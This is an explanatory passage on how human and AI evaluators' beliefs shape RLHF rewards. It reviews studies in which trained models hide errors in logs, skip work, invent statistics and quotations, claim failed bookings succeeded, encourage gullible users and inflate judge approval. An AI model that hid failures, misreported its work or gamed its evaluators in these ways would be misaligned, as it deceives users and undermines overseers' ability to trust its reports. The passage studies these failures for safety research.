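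The effect of the source label also depended on how the judge received the document. When Popov included the exam answer in the prompt, Claude's name raised its score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small follow-up with uploaded files, the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

Popov then ran a second experiment with 90 texts by language models, to check whether the first results were peculiar to the four human documents. All three judges now scored files with an AI's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a human's. For GPT and Gemini, more than 60% of the variation due to labels came from a preference that was consistent across texts. For Claude, only 18% did, and the rest depended on the particular text. A developer therefore couldn't correct a judge like Claude by measuring a single prior about AI authors and subtracting it.

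### Warning raters about the model

A rater who sees the label "Written by an AI" knows the source but still has to decide how far to trust it. A warning about errors is more direct. Its effects on false acceptances (approving wrong outputs) and false rejections (rejecting correct ones) both matter, because a rater who distrusts everything will reject correct answers too.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured how people rated right and wrong answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer general-knowledge questions correctly, then rewrite each answer once with small fabrications and once with large ones. One large fabrication changed something white to "a brilliant shade of neon green". The researchers showed a mixture of these answers to 419 people, about half of whom saw a warning beside each answer that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people,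 places, or facts".

With the warning, people marked 32% of the answers with small inventions as inaccurate, up from 25%, and 57% of those with large inventions, up from 48%. Their average rating of the correct answers barely changed, from 3.98 to 4.00 out of 5. The warning seems to have reduced false acceptances without adding false rejections, although people still missed most of the small inventions.

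General distrust would have lowered the ratings of correct answers as well. The warning probably made people read more carefully, which helped because many of the fabrications were recognisable to anyone with some general knowledge. Careful reading would presumably help less with a specialist answer that the rater cannot check. Warnings can also do harm. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Meer and colleagues (2023) in which warnings about misinformation reduced trust in authentic news.

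People clicked "dislike" on about 31% of answers with the warning and 27% without it, but clicked "like" about as often either way. A developer who collected only likes would have seen almost no benefit from the warning.

None of these warnings suggests that the model might be deceiving anyone. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer that reminds users to verify the advice because the model may not know their full situation. Recchia and colleagues' description of GPT-4 mentioned only occasional errors. No published experiment appears to have warned raters that a model may be trying to deceive them and then reported both false acceptances and false rejections.

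The results for ordinary warnings may not apply to deceptive models, because deception changes how strongly a quotation supports an answer. An honest but fallible model will probably find supporting quotations more often for its right answers than for its wrong ones, so a quotation is evidence that the answer is right. A deceptive model could attach equally convincing quotations to both, making the likelihood ratio 1. A rater who has heard only that the model makes mistakes may lower their starting confidence but still give the quotation too much weight.

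### From verdicts to training

All of these experiments collected ratings of finished texts, and none trained a model on those ratings. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* rated fallacious comments about 1.3 points below sound ones when they thought an AI was the author, but only about 0.5 points below when they thought a human was. A model trained on the more trusting ratings might argue worse, but that also depends on how easily it can produce sound arguments, what else raises its score, and how developers use the ratings. For example, if a belief shifts the ratings of all the compared outputs equally, its effect may cancel out. Similarly, if raters who have read a warning catch more crude fabrications, training on their ratings might teach a model to stop fabricating or to fabricate in ways that are harder to catch.

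## How an evaluator's belief becomes a reward

When raters compare outputs in pairs, general distrust of the model has no effect on training as long as it lowers every output's value equally, because only the difference between the two values counts in the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Let v(y) be the value that a trusting rater puts on output y, and suppose a suspicious rater subtracts the same amount c from everything the model writes. The suspicious rater's choices then follow

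P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((v(y₁) − c) − (v(y₂) − c)) = σ(v(y₁) − v(y₂))

The deduction cancels, so developers who train on either rater's choices get the same reward model and the same policy. This holds even if the deduction varies between prompts. Someone who distrusts a model's medical answers more than its recipes still compares one medical answer with another, and the extra distrust applies equally to both.

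Psychometricians, who measure abilities and attitudes, rely on the same property. In *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, Andrich contrasts paired comparisons with asking people to respond to items one at a time. Single responses depend partly on the person who gives them, and researchers have to remove that influence statistically, whereas the design of a paired-comparison experiment removes it.

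### What a comparison leaves in

Bayes' rule shows which beliefs do affect the choice. Suppose the rater knows that exactly one of two outputs is right and gives both the same prior odds. The odds that y₁ is the right one are then

(prior odds × LR₁) / (prior odds × LR₂) = LR₁ / LR₂

where LR₁ and LR₂ are the likelihood ratios that the rater applies to the two outputs. The prior odds cancel, but the likelihood ratios do not.

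Suppose a rater compares two outputs, only one of which contains a quotation, and believes that 75% of correct outputs contain quotations but only 25% of incorrect ones do. The likelihood ratio is 3 for the output with the quotation and 1/3 for the other, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the output with the quotation is the correct one. A rater who picks each output with the probability they think it is correct will pick the one with the quotation 90% of the time, regardless of how much they trust the model.

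Distrust of quotations in particular has a different effect. A rater who thinks the model quotes as often when it is wrong as when it is right has no reason to prefer either output, and picks each half the time. A rater who thinks quotations are three times as common in wrong outputs as in correct ones picks the output with the quotation only 10% of the time. Depending on what raters believe about quotations, training on their choices would teach the model to add them, ignore them, or leave them out.

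Training can also exaggerate a rater's preference. The policy that maximises the training objective multiplies the starting model's odds of writing one output over another by e^(d/τ), where d is the difference in their rewards and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. If a rater prefers the output with a quotation 90% of the time, d is ln 9. If the starting model is equally likely to write either output, the trained model writes the one with the quotation 90% of the time at τ = 1 and 99% of the time at τ = 0.5. This happens even if quotations are equally common in right and wrong outputs.

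The cancellation is exact only if raters compare odds. If they compare probabilities, general distrust can strengthen or weaken their preference for the quotation but can't reverse it. Telling raters to be more sceptical therefore shouldn't change what comparisons reward, unless raters also start to interpret some feature of the outputs differently.

### When general distrust matters

General distrust has a larger effect when raters approve or reject outputs one at a time. The table uses the same likelihood ratios for three raters who approve any output they are more than 50% confident in.

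| Confidence beforehand | Confidence in output with quotation | Confidence in output without | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 57% | Both |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | Only the one with the quotation |
| 20% | 43% | 8% | Neither |

All three raters would make the same choices in a comparison, but only the undecided rater's approvals reward the model for adding a quotation.

A constant deduction from numerical scores can be harmless. If one rater scores everything and always takes off a point, the average reward of every policy falls by a point and the best policy stays the same. The deduction matters if it would push scores below the bottom of the scale. A rater who takes two points off on a scale from 1 to 5 gives a 1 to outputs that deserve 3, 2 or 1, so the model gains nothing by improving a very bad answer to a mediocre one. The deduction also matters if one option has a fixed reward.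 Suppose a developer uses the rater's confidence as the reward but always gives 0.5 for "I don't know". The model then learns to answer if the rater is 80% confident in answers they can't check, and to say it doesn't know if the rater is 20% confident.

Comparisons also stop cancelling the prior when the rater thinks the two outputs come from different sources. If a rater gives human authors odds of 4 to 1 and AI models even odds, they will pick the supposedly human version of two identical texts 80% of the time. Developers usually avoid this by comparing outputs from the same model without labels. But if a dataset mixes human and AI writing and raters can guess which is which, training may reward the model for sounding human.

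Beliefs about a model's ability can have a similar effect. Dandekar and colleagues describe raters whose doubts about a self-driving car lower the value they give a risky manoeuvre more than the value they give a cautious one. Their paper also shows that if a rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained policy's expected return is at most δ / (1 − γ) below the best that any labelling of the same clips could have produced. The discount factor γ sets how much each later step counts relative to the one before. At γ = 0.9, an error of 1 lowers the expected return by at most 10. The proof assumes that the rater's choices contain no noise and that the trained policy follows all of them.

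### Judging work from an incomplete record

A prior can also change what training rewards when the evaluator sees only part of the model's work. A suspicious user of the installation assistant described earlier rates a silent log lower than a trusting user would, but doesn't lower the rating of a log that shows an error, so the suspicion changes the difference between the two ratings. Lang and colleagues analyse this case mathematically.

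In their model, an agent's actions take a computer through a sequence of states s. The return G(s) measures how good that sequence really is. The rater sees only observations O(s), such as the lines of a log, and forms a belief B(s | o) about how likely each sequence s seems given the observations o. The rater then values the log at the average return of these sequences, weighted by that belief, and compares logs by these values.

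Standard RLHF takes no account of the difference between what happened and what the rater saw. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns the observed return

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

apart from an added constant, which makes no difference to the best policy. Any two sequences that produce the same log get the same reward, even if one was a success and the other a disaster. The rater's belief about silent logs has become part of the reward.

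Lang and colleagues define two errors for each sequence. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the observed return exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it falls short. Each is 0 otherwise. If right answers are worth 1, wrong answers are worth 0, and the rater is always certain, the average overestimation error is the share of outputs the rater falsely accepts, and the average underestimation error is the share the rater falsely rejects.

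For a policy π, let J(π) be its average true return and J_obs(π) its average observed return. Training maximises J_obs, although developers want a high J. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimation error is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs.
- Overjustification means that the average underestimation error is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J.

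This definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues treat overjustification as a problem even though it leaves the rater better informed. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

### Why one of the two must occur

Under their theorem, a policy that maximizes observed return but not true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The comparison is with a policy that maximizes true return but not observed return.

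The proof is short. For every sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G. Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from the truly best policy to the trained one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side increases. The left-hand side must increase too, so the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls. It is called deceptive inflation when overestimation error and J_obs both rise, and overjustification when underestimation error and J both fall.

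This argument applies to any two policies where one has a higher observed return but a lower true return than the other, so it holds even if training doesn't reach the optimum. It doesn't show how often training produces such a policy or how much harm results.

To connect the theorem to RLHF, Lang and colleagues assume that a given state always produces the same observation. They also assume unlimited comparisons from a single rater with fixed values, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. They acknowledge that real people don't choose this way, but expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

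The rater's belief can take any form, but it has to stay the same when the policy changes. If the rater always knew which policy was in use and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J for every policy. The rater could then give correct feedback without looking at the log, by working out how well the policy does on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. A rater whose beliefs were accurate at the start of training can still give misleading feedback later, because the policy may learn to produce silent logs for new reasons.

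Training can also favor a policy that is worse than the best one but better than the rater thinks. Suppose a rater can't distinguish an outcome worth 10 from a disaster worth −100 and thinks they are equally likely. The rater then values either one at −45. The rater also confuses a harmless outcome worth 6 with one worth 4, thinks they are equally likely, and values either one at 5. Training therefore favors the outcome worth 6 over the one worth 10. This is a case of overjustification, because the underestimation error falls from 55 to 1 while the true return falls by 4.

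### Rewarding hidden errors

In Lang and colleagues' first software example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then either stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. If it tries, it can use ordinary logging, which records success or failure, or add a command that hides any error message.

Installing the drivers adds 1 to the agent's return, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further penalty, which is 1 in the main experiments. When the log shows the drivers being installed and nothing after that, the agent either stopped, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. A rater who puts the probability of a hidden failure at h therefore values this log at 1 − 6h. A log that shows the failure is worth −4.

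If h is the rater's probability that silence conceals a failure, hiding a failure scores higher than admitting it when 1 − 6h is greater than −4, or when h is below 5/6. Even a rater who is 80% sure that silence conceals a failure will therefore score silence higher than an admission. If the penalty for concealment were 5 instead of 1, the threshold would drop to 50%.

The table applies Lang and colleagues' formulas to two levels of suspicion and two chances that the CUDA installation succeeds.

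| Chance of success | Policy after installing the drivers | True return | Observed return, h = 50% | Observed return, h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
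| 10% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. The more suspicious rater trains the agent to do this, but the less suspicious rater trains it to hide the errors, which is deceptive inflation.

When the chance of success is only 10%, the agent should stop, but neither rater rewards stopping. The less suspicious rater again rewards hiding errors. The more suspicious one rewards trying the installation with full logging, even though it will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better than missing output that might hide one. This is overjustification, since the agent gives up 3.5 in true return to show that it isn't hiding anything.

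Making the rater more or less suspicious of silent logs would not help. An agent that stops leaves a silent log every time. An agent that tries the installation and hides errors leaves the same log when it fails, but it sometimes succeeds, and then the log shows the success. Its observed return is therefore always higher than that of stopping.

### Rewarding skipped work or needless proof

In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and now has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The ordinary installation command records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no trace in the log. The agent can also ask for a verbose log that records success, or skip NumPy altogether. If the log shows nothing about NumPy, either it installed without trouble or the agent never tried to install it.

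If we count returns from the point where Python is in place, a successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. The user dislikes reading long logs, so success with a verbose log is worth only 4. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the true returns average 2 for the ordinary command, 1.5 for the verbose one and 0 for skipping.

A trusting rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 4.5. Training therefore teaches the agent to skip the installation, because doing so earns 4.5 every time, while the ordinary command has an observed return of only 1.75. The command's return is lower because it fails half the time and leaves an error in the log.

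If a suspicious rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, they value the silent log at 0.5. The verbose command now has the highest observed return, 1.5, while the ordinary one has −0.25. The agent learns to prove that it did the work by producing logs that the user doesn't want.

The switch between these policies comes when the rater thinks silence means success in 30% of cases. Above that, the rater rewards skipping the job. The ordinary command never earns the highest reward, because it sometimes produces an error, while skipping always produces the silent log. In this example, trusting silence does more damage than distrusting it, lowering the true return by 2 rather than 0.5.

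Lang and colleagues confirmed these predictions by simulation. They calculated how often an artificial rater would prefer one state sequence to the other in each of the 28 possible pairs, fitted a reward model to these preferences, and found the policy that maximised the learned reward. The table shows the results under standard training, without any correction for the rater's belief.

| Example | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Learned behaviour | Average overestimation error | Failure |
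|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Installs CUDA, hides errors | 1.5 | Deceptive inflation |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Installs CUDA, logs errors | 0 | Overjustification |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Skips NumPy | 4.5 | Both |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Installs NumPy with a verbose log | 0 | Overjustification |

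The average underestimation error was 0 in every case, and none of the learned policies was the best available. All ten training runs for each row gave the same result. When the researchers varied the rater's belief and the size of the penalty, the CUDA agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy agent did too, except in four settings where it used verbose logging instead of skipping the installation.

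Skipping NumPy meets the definition of overjustification because the trusting rater slightly underestimates an agent that installs NumPy silently and can't underestimate one that does nothing. The agent that skips it gives the rater no evidence of anything, so the term covers some behaviour that people wouldn't normally call justification.

The same pressure can lead an agent to hide or reveal events outside its control. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a task sometimes starts badly by chance, and a useful next step would reveal this to the rater. Training can favour skipping that step to keep the bad start hidden. If the task starts well, training can favour a harmful step that reveals the good luck.

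These examples have only a few states and represent the raters with equations. They prove that a rater's belief about silence can teach an agent to hide errors or produce needless proof. Experiments are needed to find out whether people's actual beliefs have this effect on language models.

### Beliefs about features

Real raters don't assign a probability to every sequence of states that a computer might pass through. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of a few features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. In their model, the rater's score for an observation o is

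G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) · R_ω

where ε_ω(o) is how strongly the rater believes the feature ω to be present, and R_ω is how much they value it. The true return has the same form, except that it uses the features that are really there.

One example comes from an early RLHF experiment with a simulated robot hand. Raters watching videos sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only between the ball and the camera. Suppose grasping the ball is worth 10, and a rater watching such a video judges that grasping is present at a strength of 0.9. The rater's score of 9 accurately reflects how much they value grasping, but standard training credits it to holding the hand in front of the camera. If developers knew what the rater believed, they could credit the score to grasping instead. Even then, the same feedback is sometimes compatible with several sets of values.

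This model also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it. Lang and Forré mention a mathematical proof that a rater lacks the skill to check. The rater can read the whole proof but may still be too confident, or not confident enough, that it is correct.

### Telling evaluators what they expect

When a rater compares two answers that contradict each other, their beliefs about the subject don't cancel out, because at most one answer can agree with them. If a rater is 80% confident in a claim and chooses each answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it, they will choose the answer that supports the claim 80% of the time. If the claim is a common misconception, training on these choices teaches the model to repeat it.

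Economists have studied a similar incentive in the news business. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models an audience that doesn't know how accurate a news outlet is, and so judges it partly by whether its reports fit what the audience already believes. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has reason to slant its reports towards those beliefs. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* points out that this can happen even if people don't particularly want their beliefs confirmed and reporters have no agenda.

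In a simplified example of this incentive, an audience is 80% confident in a claim and thinks a source is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a guesser who is right half the time. By the audience's estimate, an expert has an 80% chance of confirming the claim and a guesser has a 50% chance. A confirming report therefore raises the audience's belief that the source is an expert from 50% to 62%, while a contradicting report lowers it to 29%.

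Now suppose the source has strong evidence against the claim, evidence that is nine times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. Starting from the same 80%, the source should conclude that the claim has a 69% chance of being false. If nobody learns the truth, confirming the claim is still better for the source's reputation. If the audience always learns the truth, a correct report raises its belief in the source's expertise to 67% and a wrong one reduces it to zero. Contradicting the claim then gives the source an expected reputation of 46%, compared with 21% for confirming it. In this example, honesty is better for the source's reputation only if the audience learns the truth more than about 56% of the time.

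The example leaves out the possibility that the audience takes slanting into account. An audience that expected weak sources to say what it wanted to hear would be more impressed by a report that contradicted its beliefs, which would reduce the incentive to slant.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less bias when people receive independent evidence about the truth, and they report empirical evidence consistent with this. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) quotes a summary of a related prediction that bias will be greater in stories whose outcomes take time to emerge.

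The same thing can happen with a language model even if it has no concern for its reputation, because training reinforces whatever raters preferred. Timing matters in the same way, since a forecast that a rater scores today may prove wrong next month. By then the policy has already learned from the score, and the effect remains unless developers go back and correct it.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. Comparing two outputs may not reduce bias in the same way, because both usually come from the same model and may contain the same mistake. Even when the outputs disagree, the rater needs independent evidence to tell which is right.

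## Trusting evaluators: training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Lang and colleagues' agents learned to hide errors from mathematically modeled raters, a case of deceptive inflation. Wen and colleagues looked for a similar effect with real language models and human evaluators. They had the evaluators judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF to see whether training had made the model more accurate or only more convincing.

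For the reading task, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose one of the two answers and argue for it. They then trained two copies, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model had learned to predict people's verdicts on arguments about questions of this kind. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to prompts the users write. For the programming task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on the two-test proxy described earlier.

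Evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions from each task. The 35 freelancers had three minutes for each reading answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and none saw the same question twice.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
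|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

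If about half the answers were right throughout, the share of right answers that people approved fell by roughly 10 percentage points with the task-specific reward model. This estimate comes from the difference between the approval and error rates, which fell by 9.6 points. Both rates include the wrong answers that people approved, so the difference depends only on right answers. Greater trust in the model would have raised approval of right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot explain this drop alone. The same calculation shows little change in the other two settings.

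Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors either. On the reading task, evaluators used their full three minutes for answers from both models. They spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones (71% on the reading task with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and 90% in programming). The programming result is statistically weaker (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for both reading results), as one would expect with ten evaluators.

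Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Whether reinforcement learning produces convincing errors therefore depends on the reward.

### Better arguments for wrong answers

The models invented evidence before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, the initial model defended the wrong answer with a loose argument about publishers' costs. The trained model gave quotations full of economic figures, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics. An evaluator who agreed with the model cited the statistics as a reason. A later section covers invented quotations and sources in more detail.

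Trained models also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up. They mostly defended one answer throughout, whereas the initial model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. When the trained models confused cause and effect, the mistake was harder to spot.

A contradiction is a useful warning because a rater can notice it without reading the passage. Suppose 5% of right arguments and 40% of wrong ones contradict themselves. An argument without a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, so a rater who began undecided should be 61% confident that it is right. If training reduces the 40% to 10%, the ratio drops to 0.95 / 0.90, and the same rater should be only 51% confident. A rater who doesn't know about the change will still be 61% confident,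 because they still believe that 40% of wrong arguments contradict themselves, which was true before training.

In the programming task, the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests.

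### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) meant to build on this experiment but ended up publishing a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* It appeared on the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference where the original paper had appeared. They reran the reading task with the general reward model and the original code, and got the original result, with the reward rising during training while accuracy slipped. But they also noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The initial model had already chosen B 88.5% of the time.

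The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before the policy read it, which may explain the result. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions. According to GPT-4o's assessments, they did not for 86 to 88% of the questions. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for this check because it chose the right answer 92 to 95% of the time when given the full story.

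The reward models scored the policy's argument without access to the story, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. They couldn't check whether a quotation appeared in the story or whether the story supported the answer, so they could only reward arguments that resembled the ones people had approved or preferred in the training data. The policy usually had no way to find the right answer, so improving its arguments was almost the only way to raise its reward.

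Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't process most of the stories whole. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose with the reward. As a check, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the story again, as in the original code.

| Training run | Policy | Access to the story | Accuracy |
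|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Llama 2, answer first | Policy sees 482 tokens, reward model sees nothing | About 52% → 50% |
| Repaired setup | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Both see the full story | 49% → 72% |
| Repaired setup with the story withheld | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | As in the original | Stays close to 50% |

(An appendix to the post describes the repaired run's accuracy as rising from 36% to 70%. Guessing would score 50%, so the low starting figure may include answers that the model failed to finish.)

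Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy. They write that the missing information was entirely responsible for it, but it did not return when they removed that information again in their last run. The older model, or the habit of answering before reasoning, may also have been necessary for reward hacking. They did not test changes to these two factors separately.

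Another possible explanation is that the repaired setup marked whether each quotation in an argument matched the story, and told the reward model to distrust those that didn't. If these marks remained when the story was withheld, the reward model could still have penalised invented quotations.

Whether the run with the story withheld shows reward hacking also depends on how the term is defined. Wen and colleagues mainly found that people approved more wrong answers while accuracy hardly changed, and the accuracy of their reading model fell by only about two points. In the run with the story withheld, the reward rose and accuracy stayed near chance, which is compatible with arguments becoming more persuasive without becoming more correct. Someone would have to show those arguments to people to test whether they did become more persuasive.

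### The reply, and what survives it

Wen and colleagues replied that they had kept the story from the reward model on purpose. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer, and that judges in earlier research on debate between AI models hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned this restriction and that those earlier judges had other information. Wen and colleagues said of the shortened stories that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power of the leading laboratories. They still describe the effect as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

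Their defence of the reward model is partly reasonable, since nobody reads 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But their own evaluators had the passage and could search it for a quotation, while the reward model could not. The defence is weaker for the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers about a text would normally let the model read it, and would probably look for a fault if it always answered "B".

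Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming training. They had an academic budget, and each run with full stories used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They found that the programming setup cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

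The finding that people approved more wrong outputs from these models after training still holds, however odd the training was. But the critique makes the claim that standard RLHF has this effect much weaker, at least for the reading task. The programming result is better supported because its reward did involve running the programs, though only on two easy tests.

In the two studies, accuracy with the same newer model reached 72% when the policy and reward model could read the story and stayed near 50% when they couldn't. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward model's ability to check answers against the story, because the policy got the story too. But the initial policy scored about 50% even with the full story, so the reward must have helped it learn to use what it read. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' models gave more right answers and fewer misleading ones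 when the reward tracked true correctness.

### Users who can't see what the assistant did

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. Carroll had helped lead an earlier study of that risk, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The study trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

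In one set of conversations, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returns an error, but the user sees only the assistant's messages. If the assistant mentions the error, the user tends to give a bad rating. During training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to act as though it hadn't yet tried to book, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

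This conversation has the same problem as the silent installation log. More careful users would do no better unless they could see the tool's output or a confirmation from the airline.

In these scenarios the tool failed, so an honest assistant had no booking to offer. An assistant whose bookings usually work would gain less by inventing one. Williams and colleagues also chose situations in which they expected problems, and real users may give an honest report of an error a higher rating than the simulated users did. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this strategy if the ratings reward it. The model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at first, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

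Another experiment varied how many users were easy to influence. Users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs. Most rated good advice higher, but some users, whose background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement higher. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

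These users know what they want to hear, so they are not failing to check an answer. The result is still relevant to raters who can't check answers, because it shows that a model can learn to treat evaluators differently. If some raters' writing reveals that they are trusting, training could in principle teach a model to give them unsupported claims and give other raters careful answers. The experiment did not test that possibility with factual answers.

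Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Having an AI judge filter out problematic conversations worked better, although the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true, and introduces a Bullshit Index to measure a model's indifference to truth. It also tests for four kinds of statement: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. In tests that included 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants, RLHF significantly increased bullshit.

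*Machine Bullshit* found that prompting models to reason before answering made empty rhetoric and paltering more common. Reasoning first is one of the changes Chandna and colleagues made in their repaired setup, but it probably doesn't protect against misleading answers unless the reward also distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Machine Bullshit* measures how models speak rather than whether evaluators believe them, so it only supplements Wen and colleagues' human study.

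### AI judges without an answer key

AI judges are easier to study than people because researchers can have them score thousands of answers and compare each verdict with the truth. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both policy and judge. The model wrote four answers to each school maths problem and judged them without seeing the correct one. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou had the model answer with little reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so that there were many wrong answers the judge could accept.

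The judge's pass rate on 1,319 new problems rose from 72% to 94% over two rounds of training, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The pass rate depends on three quantities:

pass rate = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With 21% of answers right, its overall acceptance rate was roughly 72% (0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65). After one of the three training runs, it still accepted 96% of right answers, but it accepted 91% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of its approval fell from about 1.5 to about 1.07, so an approved answer's chance of being right fell from 28% to 21%, barely better than that of an answer picked at random.

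When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead of getting the judge's approval, its accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy stayed about the same. The questions and training method were the same in both runs, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation.

Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Llama 3.1's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma 3's rose from 76% to 92%. Zhou then trained a policy that earned a reward only if judges from three model families all approved. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A panel of judges offers limited protection when they share a belief about what right answers look like, as does a panel of raters who share a misconception.

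The judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before using the submitted one, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that commits to its own solution will approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. The check therefore depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and Zhou found that it made a small judge perform worse on harder programming tasks.

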